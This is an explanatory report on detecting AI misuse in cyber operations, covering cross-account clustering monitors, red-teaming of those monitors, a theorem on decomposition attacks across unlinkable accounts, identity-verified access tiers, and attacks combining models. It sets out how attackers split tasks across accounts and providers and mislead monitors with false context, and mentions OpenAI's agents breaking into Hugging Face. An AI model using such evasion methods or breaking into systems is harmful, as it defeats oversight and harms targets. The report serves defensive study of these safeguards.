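5. The monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster. If the sum passes a threshold and enough of the scores are at least moderately high, the monitor calls a second language model. It also calls this model when the new request's own score is high but just short of a refusal.
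6. The second model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, including those from other accounts, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard monitor refuses requests that score at least 0.8, and that a cluster gets a joint reading once it has three scores above 0.4 that sum to at least 1.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6. The standard monitor would allow all three, but the scores sum to 1.6, so the third request triggers a joint reading.

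The clusters also keep the monitor fast, because it compares each new request only with the cluster centres instead of with every earlier session. If a million sessions formed 5,000 clusters, each request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second model is the slow part, but the monitor calls it so rarely that about 99% of requests take hardly longer than with a standard monitor.

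### Results at two traffic ratios

The researchers tested the monitor on an operation split between two models. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, had the overall goal and gave narrow tasks to fresh sessions of GPT-5.2, a stronger model. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with this help. The monitor received only GPT-5.2's sessions, mixed with harmless ones from coding and web tasks.

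In the table, an operation counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Operations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
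| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, clustering raised recall from 55% to 65.8% without refusing any more legitimate work. At 85% recall, it halved false refusals. It also caught operations up to 31% earlier, measured in attacker turns. The researchers warn that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although the settings in the table don't show this clearly.

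A false positive rate of 1.47% is still very high for a large provider. Among 10 million harmless conversations a day, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in 147,000. Checking each of these for five minutes would take 12,250 hours of work a day.

Real attacks are also much rarer than those in the test, a point Pramod and colleagues make about misuse benchmarks in general. The earlier base-rate example had about 10,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one, compared with about 100 at the test's higher ratio. Even if the monitor refused all 1,000 attack sessions in that example, more than 99% of the sessions it interrupted would be harmless.

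The harmless traffic probably made the test easier, because the monitor didn't have to distinguish attackers from penetration testers doing similar work. It only had to separate security exercises, which the test's rules treated as forbidden, from ordinary coding and browsing. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a newer model might do better with the same evidence.

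Refusing one request doesn't end an operation. Finding a cluster of accounts may be more useful, because it gives investigators a short list to examine together.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six red-teamers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor to find weaknesses. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's scores and clusters, which real attackers normally can't.

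The researchers found two main faults in the monitor. Superficial differences between related requests could scatter an operation over neighbouring clusters, which delayed reading the requests together. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. They changed the monitor to check each request against a group of related clusters and pass only the most suspicious entries to the second model.

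Surprisingly, the monitor in the exercise became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated in other sessions, even under new user IDs, because the testers kept reusing variants of earlier attempts. Extra text within a single conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens. The monitor also caught 82% of sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second model with false context.

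These results are encouraging because the testers knew so much about the defence. But the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an operation.

### Links from habits and hidden goals

The clustering monitor finds requests about similar topics, but an attacker's habits might also link requests about different ones. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in a simulated organisation whose AI agents all send their traffic through one gateway. An outsider gives malicious instructions to several agents in separate attacks, and the gateway has to identify which sessions came from the same outsider.

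Their method compares two sessions by the order in which the agents call tools (including what they do after an error), by the timing of the calls, and by the writing style of the prompts. It measures style through short runs of characters. The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.6 × tool-use similarity + 0.0 × timing similarity + 0.4 × style similarity

The researchers chose the weights on a separate set of labelled sessions, where timing did not improve the results. The method reached an AUC of 0.82 for deciding whether two sessions belonged to the same attacker, while adapted single-session detectors stayed close to 0.5. However, the attackers were simulated, and real people's habits may be less distinct.

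An AUC of 0.82 would also be far too low for comparing all of a provider's sessions. A million sessions form about 500 billion pairs, so wrongly linking one unrelated pair in 1,000 would create about 500 million false links. Among 1,000 sessions that another monitor had already flagged as suspicious, the same error rate would create about 500 false links. Park and colleagues therefore propose their method as a second stage.

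*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find split operations without any account data. It uses an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, trained to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together even when they concern different subjects. TwinGate refuses a request that lands close enough to an earlier one. A second encoder, without this training, detects near-copies of earlier requests, and TwinGate repeats its earlier decision for those. This prevents it from refusing a harmless question just because many people ask it.

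TwinGate refused at least one fragment from more than 76% of harmful goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In one test, the first refusal came on average between the second and third fragments. These figures are much better than the clustering monitor's, but the test was different. The harmful goals came from public safety benchmarks and the harmless requests from general collections of instructions. Few honest users in such a test would need the same pieces as an attacker, so the encoder could succeed partly by learning which subjects tend to appear in harmful goals.

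### When the records contain no link

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by the first author of the TwinGate paper, examines the harder case in which honest users do ask for the same pieces. It assumes a provider with unlimited computing power and a complete history of requests. The provider knows exactly which piece of an attack each request would supply, and the only thing it doesn't know is who combines the answers.

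Suppose a harmful task needs pieces A, B and C, and three new accounts each request one of them. One attacker might own all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers might each need one piece for honest work. If the text, times and account details are the same in both cases, the provider cannot tell from its records which one happened.

Any monitor that relies on those records must treat the two cases alike. It can refuse a piece and turn away an honest user, or allow all three and let the attack succeed. As with identical single requests, better analysis wouldn't help, because embeddings, classifier scores and activations are all computed from the same records.

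Three matching pieces are suspicious in themselves if hardly anyone else requests them. But if honest users request all three every day, complete sets will constantly appear by chance. The more honest requests look like the attacker's, the more of them a provider would block in stopping the attack.

#### The formula

Call a harmless request for one of the attacker's pieces a matched request. For an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success that any provider can achieve is

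attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The terms are:

- Attack success is the probability that the attacker obtains every piece of a task. If the provider protects some tasks better than others, the formula refers to the least protected one.
- B is the number of matched requests that the provider refuses, on average, during one attack campaign.
- D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task with certainty. To calculate it, take the piece of each task that has the fewest matched requests, then add those numbers together.

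In the proof, the provider needs to withhold only one piece per task, so it chooses the one that the fewest honest users want. Suppose one attack request is hidden among d matched requests and nothing distinguishes them. A rule that refuses the attack request with probability r will also refuse each matched request with probability r, or d × r of them on average. Over all the tasks, the average is D × r, where D is the sum of the d values. A provider that will accept an average of B such refusals can therefore stop the attack with probability at most B/D. It can reach that limit by making one random choice per campaign, either to refuse every request for the chosen pieces or to refuse none.

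#### The worked case

Sun and colleagues apply the formula to 91 programming tasks made up of 365 pieces in total, with one matched request for each piece. Each task's rarest piece therefore has one matched request, so D = 91.

To stop every attack, the provider has to refuse 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%. If it limits refusals to 1% of matched requests, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. The same formula gives the other rows in the table.

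| Matched requests refused | B | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 3.65 | 96.0% |
| 5% | 18.25 | 79.9% |
| 10% | 36.5 | 59.9% |
| 24.9% | 91 | 0% |

One honest user per piece is an artificially small number, but using larger numbers changes the results little. With the 11,393 matched requests the researchers collected, D rises to 1,998, and full protection requires refusing 17.5% of the requests. Limiting refusals to 1% leaves attack success at about 94%. If every piece had ten times as many honest users, B and D would both grow tenfold and the percentages would stay the same.

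These percentages apply to matched requests, which may be a tiny part of a provider's traffic. In one of the researchers' simulations, matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, and a provider with perfect knowledge of the pieces could have stopped every attack by refusing about 0.016% of all harmless requests. Although few, these refusals would fall almost entirely on people who do this kind of work, including the security researchers who already complain about blocked requests. Real monitors would also make mistakes in recognising the pieces and would refuse unrelated requests.

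### The assumptions behind the limit

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The attack request is equally likely to be any of the matching requests, given everything the provider can see.
- The attacker follows a fixed plan and tries to obtain each piece once.
- The listed pieces are the only route to the harmful result.
- No piece serves two tasks.
- The provider knows which piece of each task has the fewest matched requests.

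The ban on shared pieces may somewhat inflate the share of requests a provider has to refuse. When the researchers let tasks share 80% of their pieces, full protection required refusing 13.4% of matched requests, down from 17.5%, because one refusal could disrupt several tasks.

The first assumption matters much more. If honest users keep requesting the same pieces from stable, recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new accounts, the provider can allow the familiar accounts and refuse the new ones. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack limited to one attempt and refused only 0.8% of matched requests. However, attack success in that arrangement rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

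Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on their tasks, from no defence at all to a ledger given perfect information about the pieces. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Under the best policy that met both limits, 97.6% of attacks still succeeded.

The perfect ledger stopped every attack when it combined the pieces from all users, but it also refused 22% of matched requests. When it kept a separate list for each account, much as Magnet does, it stopped none, because every piece came from a new account and the ledger couldn't link them. A monitor that also had data on who combined the answers stopped every attack and refused no honest requests.

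The experiment is weaker evidence about the clustering monitor. The researchers' version read single requests, while the original reads an agent's session. It also used a judge with only 2 billion parameters, which gave almost every request the same score in one check. The threshold they selected blocked nothing. TwinGate also blocked nothing, at first partly because its settings covered only about 4% of the median request. After the researchers fixed this, it still rated almost every request as extremely similar to an earlier one, so no threshold could separate them within the limits.

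The tests couldn't have shown that real attackers leave traces. The researchers rotated which matching request counted as the attacker's, so nothing visible could identify it. This is a sound way to check the theory, but it builds the first assumption into the data.

### Shared traces or none

The clustering monitor and the theorem reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about attackers and honest users.

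| | Clustering monitor | Unlinkability theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of one operation | Similar enough to cluster | No visible connection |
| Harmless traffic | Ordinary coding and web tasks | Includes requests for the same pieces |
| Result | Catches 65.8% of operations at a 1.47% false positive rate | In the worked cases, even the best possible monitor lets about 94% to 96% of attacks succeed if it can refuse only 1% of matched requests |
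| Main uncertainty | Performance on honest security work and rarer attacks | How often real attackers leave no trace |

Known attackers behave more like those in the clustering test. They have habits, preferred tools and deadlines, and some groups reuse target lists and instruction files across many sessions. Even the red-teamers, who could watch the monitor work, kept trying variants of earlier attempts. But this evidence is biased, because operations that left no trace are the least likely to appear in a provider's reports.

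The theorem is more realistic for generic work. Many programmers need code that reads files, sends data or checks a password, and their requests may not show where the code will run. If the attacker asks for such code from a new account, the provider may have no way to connect the request to the attacker's other accounts.

Both situations can occur within one operation. In the six-step example, the research on the target and the sorting of the copied files probably both contain the victim's name, which could link them if they come from two accounts. The clustering monitor might still miss the link, because researching a company and sorting documents are different subjects and would probably fall into different clusters. A search for rare names or files, like the links in FragBench's graph, would be more likely to find it. The tool-writing in step 2 may contain neither the name nor anything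 else unusual, which would make it closer to the theorem's case.

The formula also suggests that a provider can disrupt some operations even when it can't link the accounts. The effect on honest users depends on the piece that the fewest of them use, so a provider can disrupt an operation that needs one unusual piece while affecting few honest users, however common the other pieces are. An attack is hard to stop only if every piece is common. Nobody can yet say how many attacks are like this, because public data don't show who combines answers outside the service. Clustering therefore seems worth using against attackers who leave traces, but its recall in tests isn't a good estimate of its recall against careful attackers.

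### The privacy objection

A provider has to keep data from everyone's sessions to compare them across accounts, and nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong. The clustering monitor stores embeddings and suspicious text, and its second model reads several customers' text together. An honest user's request can then fail because of what strangers wrote, and the provider may be unable to explain why without revealing the strangers' conversations.

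False positives also reduce users' privacy. At the monitor's false positive rate of 1.47%, employees who reviewed every flagged conversation would open 147,000 harmless ones for every 10 million conversations. An automated second check would reduce that number, but customers might object to having their conversations compared even if no employee saw the result.

Linking accounts by writing style also creates a privacy problem, because people have good reasons to keep accounts apart. A journalist might use a separate account to protect a source, and an employee might not want questions about an illness connected to a work account. A system that links an attacker's accounts by style could link theirs too, which would be a problem even if it never identified them by name.

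Providers can reduce the intrusion, but often by giving up evidence:

- They can store embeddings instead of text. An embedding still reflects what the text was about, and investigators can't read it to check an alarm.
- They can delete data after a few days, but would then miss slow operations.
- They can compare only requests that already look suspicious, which would leave out the most harmless-looking fragments.
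- They can keep only summaries without names, as Clio does, but these lose links between sessions and may still leak private information, the subject of *CLIOPATRA*.

TwinGate also has a privacy problem, even though it uses no account data. It stores two embeddings for every request, and the text they were made from may identify the user.

The objection applies most strongly to routine human review and to linking all users by style. It applies less to a brief automated comparison of requests that a classifier has already flagged as suspicious, because providers already scan conversations for misuse and the comparison would involve far fewer people. The clustering monitor could work roughly this way if it quickly discarded low-scoring requests, but it would then be least effective against the split operations that are hardest to detect.

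Sun and colleagues suggest other evidence, including payment, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials, which let users prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. This evidence could reduce the need to compare what users write, but requiring it could exclude people who can't pay or can't get the credential.

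## Identity checks and restricted access to cyber capabilities

Information about who opened an attacker's accounts might link them even when nothing in the requests does. If the attacker in the six-step operation had to show the same passport to open both accounts at Provider A, the provider could link steps 1 and 6 without comparing the requests. Identity checks also let a provider reserve its most powerful cyber capabilities for customers it has vetted.

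### What each signal links

| Signal | What it can link | What weakens it | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID, sometimes with a live photo | Accounts that one person opened | Stolen or borrowed identities | People without accepted documents or with good reasons to use a pseudonym |
| Business registration | Accounts of one organisation | Shell companies, accounts that many employees share | New and informal organisations |
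| Payment details | Accounts that one card or bank account pays for | Stolen cards, resellers | People without a bank card |
| Device data, such as browser settings | Accounts that people use on one machine | API traffic, which often comes from servers | Users who block tracking, households that share a computer |
| Network addresses | Accounts that connect from one place | Offices and mobile networks that put many people behind one address | Travellers, users of privacy services |
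| Limits on new accounts | Nothing, but each extra account takes more time or money | Older accounts that an attacker steals | Honest newcomers |

Some matches are much stronger evidence than others. Three accounts on one payment card probably have the same owner or employer, but 3,000 accounts on a university's network may have nothing else in common.

Making accounts expensive deters attackers who need many accounts more than those who need only a few. If each new account cost an attacker $100 in fees and effort, someone who needed 1,000 accounts to test a provider's safeguards would have to spend $100,000. A group that needed three accounts to rob a company would spend only $300, which would hardly deter it.

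All these signals describe the account's owner, who may not be the person using it. A reseller can pass every check and then sell access to strangers. A company's registration number doesn't show which employee sent a request. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the verified identity is the victim's. Anthropic found attackers who had used one stolen key for about three weeks. Identity checks therefore also need strong account security.

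### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in defence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that approved individuals and organisations have been able to apply for since August:

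- Daybreak Blue gives access to general models without the classifiers that normally screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, including those who review code, analyse malware or respond to incidents.
- Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained for security research. They refuse fewer requests for work such as penetration testing.

OpenAI tested how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one exploit.

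| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference in this test, because the model itself still refused nearly everything. Blue probably helps more with the less extreme work that the test leaves out. The test also measures whether a model responds, not whether its exploits work.

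Individuals must show a government ID and pass a "know your customer" check, the kind banks carry out, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login secret that stays on a physical device. Members without one return to ordinary access. On the application form for organisations, OpenAI's customers identify themselves, name a contact, explain their plans and make legal attestations.

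OpenAI continues to monitor approved customers and restricts what they may use the models for. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would supervise Red customers closely, since the model they get is much better at malicious tasks. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that some companies can also benefit from the restricted models through a security firm that uses them on clients' behalf. The firm may then know much more about the client than OpenAI does.

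### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra further. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that Daybreak Blue customers would get access once OpenAI was confident in the model's calibration. The public version could review code for security problems but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

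Astra's safeguards also vary between ordinary accounts. If OpenAI considers an account higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring systems examine more context. This lets the company act on evidence too weak to justify a ban. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI rates accounts, so an honest user with a poor rating may not know what to correct. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would initially cause more friction than it wanted and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

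On 5 November, OpenAI released a version of Astra for authorised security research, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces. Selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, with the remaining approved Red customers due to receive it over the following weeks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists several new safeguards:

- OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation.
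- It limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services.
- By default, it accepts API requests only from approved networks.

The network rule makes a stolen key less useful, because a thief would usually need access to the customer's network as well. The authorisation check could help with the penetration tester whose contract ended on Friday, but only if the customer gives OpenAI accurate information about the contract.

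These protections matter because approved accounts have become more valuable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. These results have had little independent verification so far.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers.

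| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Photo ID for individuals, registration details for organisations | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, company-controlled devices | Proof of authority to test critical systems, review with the US government |
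| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and public information about its services, and provide a recent client reference or similar document. An in-house team must also show that its organisation has an established security programme, for example through a certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for a year.

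Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards, and only for the work in the customer's tier. Some requests remain banned in every tier, even for verified professionals, including any with stated malicious intent. Anthropic normally requires approved customers to let it retain their data and to allow human review of automated flags. Organisations exempt from data retention can still use the programme, but only for internal work.

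The programme also addresses stolen keys. Defense Access customers must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use API keys at all. Anthropic's console already requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn API keys off. Under the seven-day rule, the key that attackers used for three weeks would have expired much sooner, but seven days still gives an attacker a lot of time. In another breach Anthropic describes, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

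A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for clients. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work, and for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. This rule stops honest firms from passing verified access to people Anthropic hasn't checked, but Anthropic still has to detect dishonest firms that break it.

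People who use Claude through another company's platform can apply for the first two tiers with an enrolment link from that platform. If their platform offers the link, this could help users like the one on Cursor's forum who had nobody to ask for looser safeguards.

### How tiers change the detection problem

Tiered access simplifies a classifier's task. If the same rules apply to everyone, the classifier has to infer whether a request for an exploit comes from a tester or an attacker. If only verified customers may have exploits, it just has to detect exploit requests from unverified users, whatever their purpose.

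In the earlier example, 20 attackers and 20,000 honest users sent the same request, so the provider had to either refuse or allow them all. Suppose that 19,000 of the honest users and two of the attackers pass an identity check.

| | Honest users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, so the provider helps | 19,000 | 2 |
| Unverified, so the provider refuses | 1,000 | 18 |

The provider now stops 90% of the attackers and turns away 5% of the honest users. The classifier is no better than before, so the improvement comes entirely from the identity check. If ten attackers passed the check, the provider would stop only half of them.

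The provider still has to monitor verified users, but attackers are rarer among them. In this example, about one verified user in 9,500 is an attacker, compared with one in 1,000 before. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, an alarm about a verified user is therefore more likely to be false. However, investigators know who the customer is and can ask for evidence of permission.

A rule that bars unverified users from advanced security work also changes which flags count as false positives. Many of the flags that Google DeepMind's probe wrongly raised on harmless security requests might count as correct under such a rule. A provider could therefore report a lower false positive rate while refusing just as many honest researchers.

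#### Fragments that look like ordinary programming

A classifier that looks for advanced cyber work would allow a request for code that finds files, compresses them and sends them to a server. It would correctly judge that the request is not advanced cyber work, even if the user wanted the code to steal data rather than back it up.

To catch such a fragment, the provider would have to require identity checks for ordinary programming. If 20 attackers and a million honest programmers asked for similar code, the provider would check 50,000 honest people for each attacker, and the attackers might still pass.

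In the six-step operation, access tiers would not affect step 1 or step 6, because researching a company and sorting documents aren't advanced cyber work. Provider B might refuse step 2 if the attacker asked for an openly offensive tool, but would probably help with parts that resembled normal software.

Access tiers are most useful when an operation needs an openly offensive piece that the attacker's private model can't produce. Few honest users are likely to need that piece, so, by the logic of the unlinkability theorem, withholding it also harms them less than withholding most other pieces.

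Attackers can do serious damage without the most restricted models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted cyber operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, including thefts from thousands of organisations. It found no malicious cyber activity on its more restricted models, Fable and Mythos. The restrictions may have kept attackers away from these stronger models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

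### Customer-identification rules

OpenAI and Anthropic set the rules of these programmes themselves, but a legal duty could cover more companies. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report some of those who train large AI models.

The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement for AI training. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, which he left in place.

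The proposal covered services that let customers run software of their choice. This describes a rented server better than a model API, so the rule might not have applied to ordinary API customers. It could still have helped with the part of a split operation that model providers can't see. If a foreign attacker rented an American server to run the private model in steps 4 and 5, the cloud company would have a record of the customer's identity. The rule wouldn't help against an attacker who used their own hardware or a foreign cloud company.

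### Objections and replies

Identity checks require people to give a company sensitive documents, and a leak could expose researchers who investigate criminals or hostile governments. The companies limit this burden by asking for verification only when someone wants advanced help. Anthropic says customers can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining its programme. But a researcher who must work under a pseudonym still can't get the looser safeguards.

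Independent researchers can also fail the checks for reasons they can't discover. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but then being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they couldn't escalate the case. This is one user's account, and the researcher suspected a bug, but it shows why applicants need a working appeal process.

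Large firms have an advantage because they already have certificates, managed devices and staff to complete applications. Anthropic accepts smaller testing firms, but its requirement for two certified testers can exclude someone who works alone. Individuals can apply only for its Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. OpenAI offers Daybreak Red to approved individuals. It is also backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential-service providers with limited resources, according to International Business Times Australia. The subsidy doesn't help independent researchers pass the checks.

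The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own test gives the complaint some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of advanced requests under Blue. OpenAI can reply that Red exists for this work and that unrestricted access would help attackers too. The strength of that reply depends on how much better OpenAI's models are than the open-weight ones.

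Defenders may also need access before they have time to apply for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argues that Daybreak Blue solves the problem that kept Hugging Face's responders from using frontier models during the incident. But it helps only teams that already have approval. Although Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for an application process, two days is a very long wait for a company with an intruder in its network.

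## Operations that use models from several companies

All the measures described so far work inside one company, so even a perfect monitor would have only that company's records. An attacker who fails Provider A's identity check can still open an account with Provider B. In the six-step operation, Provider A might link its two steps with certainty and know the customer's name, yet know nothing about the tool that Provider B's model wrote. The attacker who breached Mexican government systems used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

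### Models that are safe alone

Developers usually test a new model for misuse on its own. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that such tests can miss misuse that combines models. The researchers paired strong models that nearly always refused harmful requests with weaker, downloadable models that rarely refused but often lacked the skill to succeed. The strong models received only harmless requests, so their safeguards had nothing to block.

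One experiment tested whether models could write working code with a deliberate security flaw, using 300 test cases. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3, and the weaker ones came from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. The table shows the weaker models' success rates.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
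| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Other pairs gained much less than the one that jumped from about 3% to 43%. Jones and colleagues also tried dividing the task but giving every part to the same model. That barely helped Llama 2 70B and didn't help Claude 3 Opus, so the gain came from combining models with different strengths. The scores are approximate because GPT-4 judged the code and Claude 3 Opus wrote the test questions.

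These models are now several generations old. Success mostly rose when either model in a pair improved, so Jones and colleagues expected the problem to grow. The 2025 conference version of *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* kept the same conclusion. The clustering monitor's developers later found a similar effect with newer models, since gpt-oss-120b could solve hard security exercises only with GPT-5.2's help. Their study also tests detection, which Jones and colleagues didn't attempt. But both studies pair one monitored model with one that an attacker could run privately. Neither measures how well two companies that monitor their models would detect an operation split between them.

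### Four components out of six

Companies that combine their records could detect an attack that each would miss alone. Suppose an attack has six components, and each provider uses a checklist like Magnet's that flags a customer who has obtained at least four. The attacker gets components 1 and 2 from Provider A, 3 and 4 from Provider B, and 5 and 6 from Provider C. Each provider correctly marks its two components and raises no alert. A pooled list would contain all six, which is more than the four needed for an alert.

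The providers could instead lower their thresholds to two, but this would flag many more honest customers. Suppose an honest person uses all three services and has an independent 10% chance of obtaining each component from each service. The last column gives the chance that this person triggers at least one alert.

| Rule | Catches the attack? | Honest customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records, threshold of four | No | 0.4% |
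| Separate records, threshold of two | Yes | 31% |
| Pooled records, threshold of four | Yes | 5% |

Pooling is much better than lowering the thresholds, but it still flags about 13 times as many honest customers as the original rule. Most of the extra flags would fall on people who use several companies' models, because their lists fill up faster.

The pool also needs a way to match a user's accounts across companies. Provider B can't identify a user from Provider A's account number, and an attacker can give each company a different name and email address. A coding tool that offers several companies' models might have all the sessions under one account, but those companies usually don't have that record.

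In the six-step operation, the pooled records of Providers A and B cover four steps, the minimum for an alert. The attacker ran the other two on a private model. If the attacker moved one more step to that model, the pooled records would cover only three, too few for an alert.

### Models that no provider watches

Companies cannot recover a conversation by sharing information if none of them received it. How much this matters depends on what privately run models can do. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared downloadable models with closed ones, which companies run on their own servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts downloadable models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for downloadable models released between January and September 2025.

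AISI measured the gap by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and comparing release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats its simulations as weaker evidence because there are few of them and none include active defenders.

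The open models' safeguards hardly affected the tests, and price wasn't an obstacle either. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models.

The estimate may not hold for the newest closed models. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, another open model, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block offensive work.

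If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, monitoring a closed model mostly delays attacks, giving defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Monitoring is most useful on the newest models, because once an open model matches an older closed one, an attacker whom the provider refuses can get similar help from the open model.

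Monitoring older models still has some value, because attackers don't always switch to open ones. The operations Anthropic recently disrupted used its hosted models even though capable open models existed. But as open models improve, an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring needs a closed model for fewer steps, so its provider receives fewer fragments of the attack.

A developer can also use a closed model to help build an open one through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that this can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. If providers can detect distillation on a large scale, they may slow the spread of cyber abilities to models that nobody monitors. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported for Bloomberg that rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were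 sharing information to detect distillation.

### What companies share

The three companies share that information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Meserole directs. Its other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All of them had signed a voluntary sharing agreement by March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* recounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what it covers:

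- flaws in models and their safeguards, including jailbreaks
- threats to the models themselves, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including offensive cyber skills

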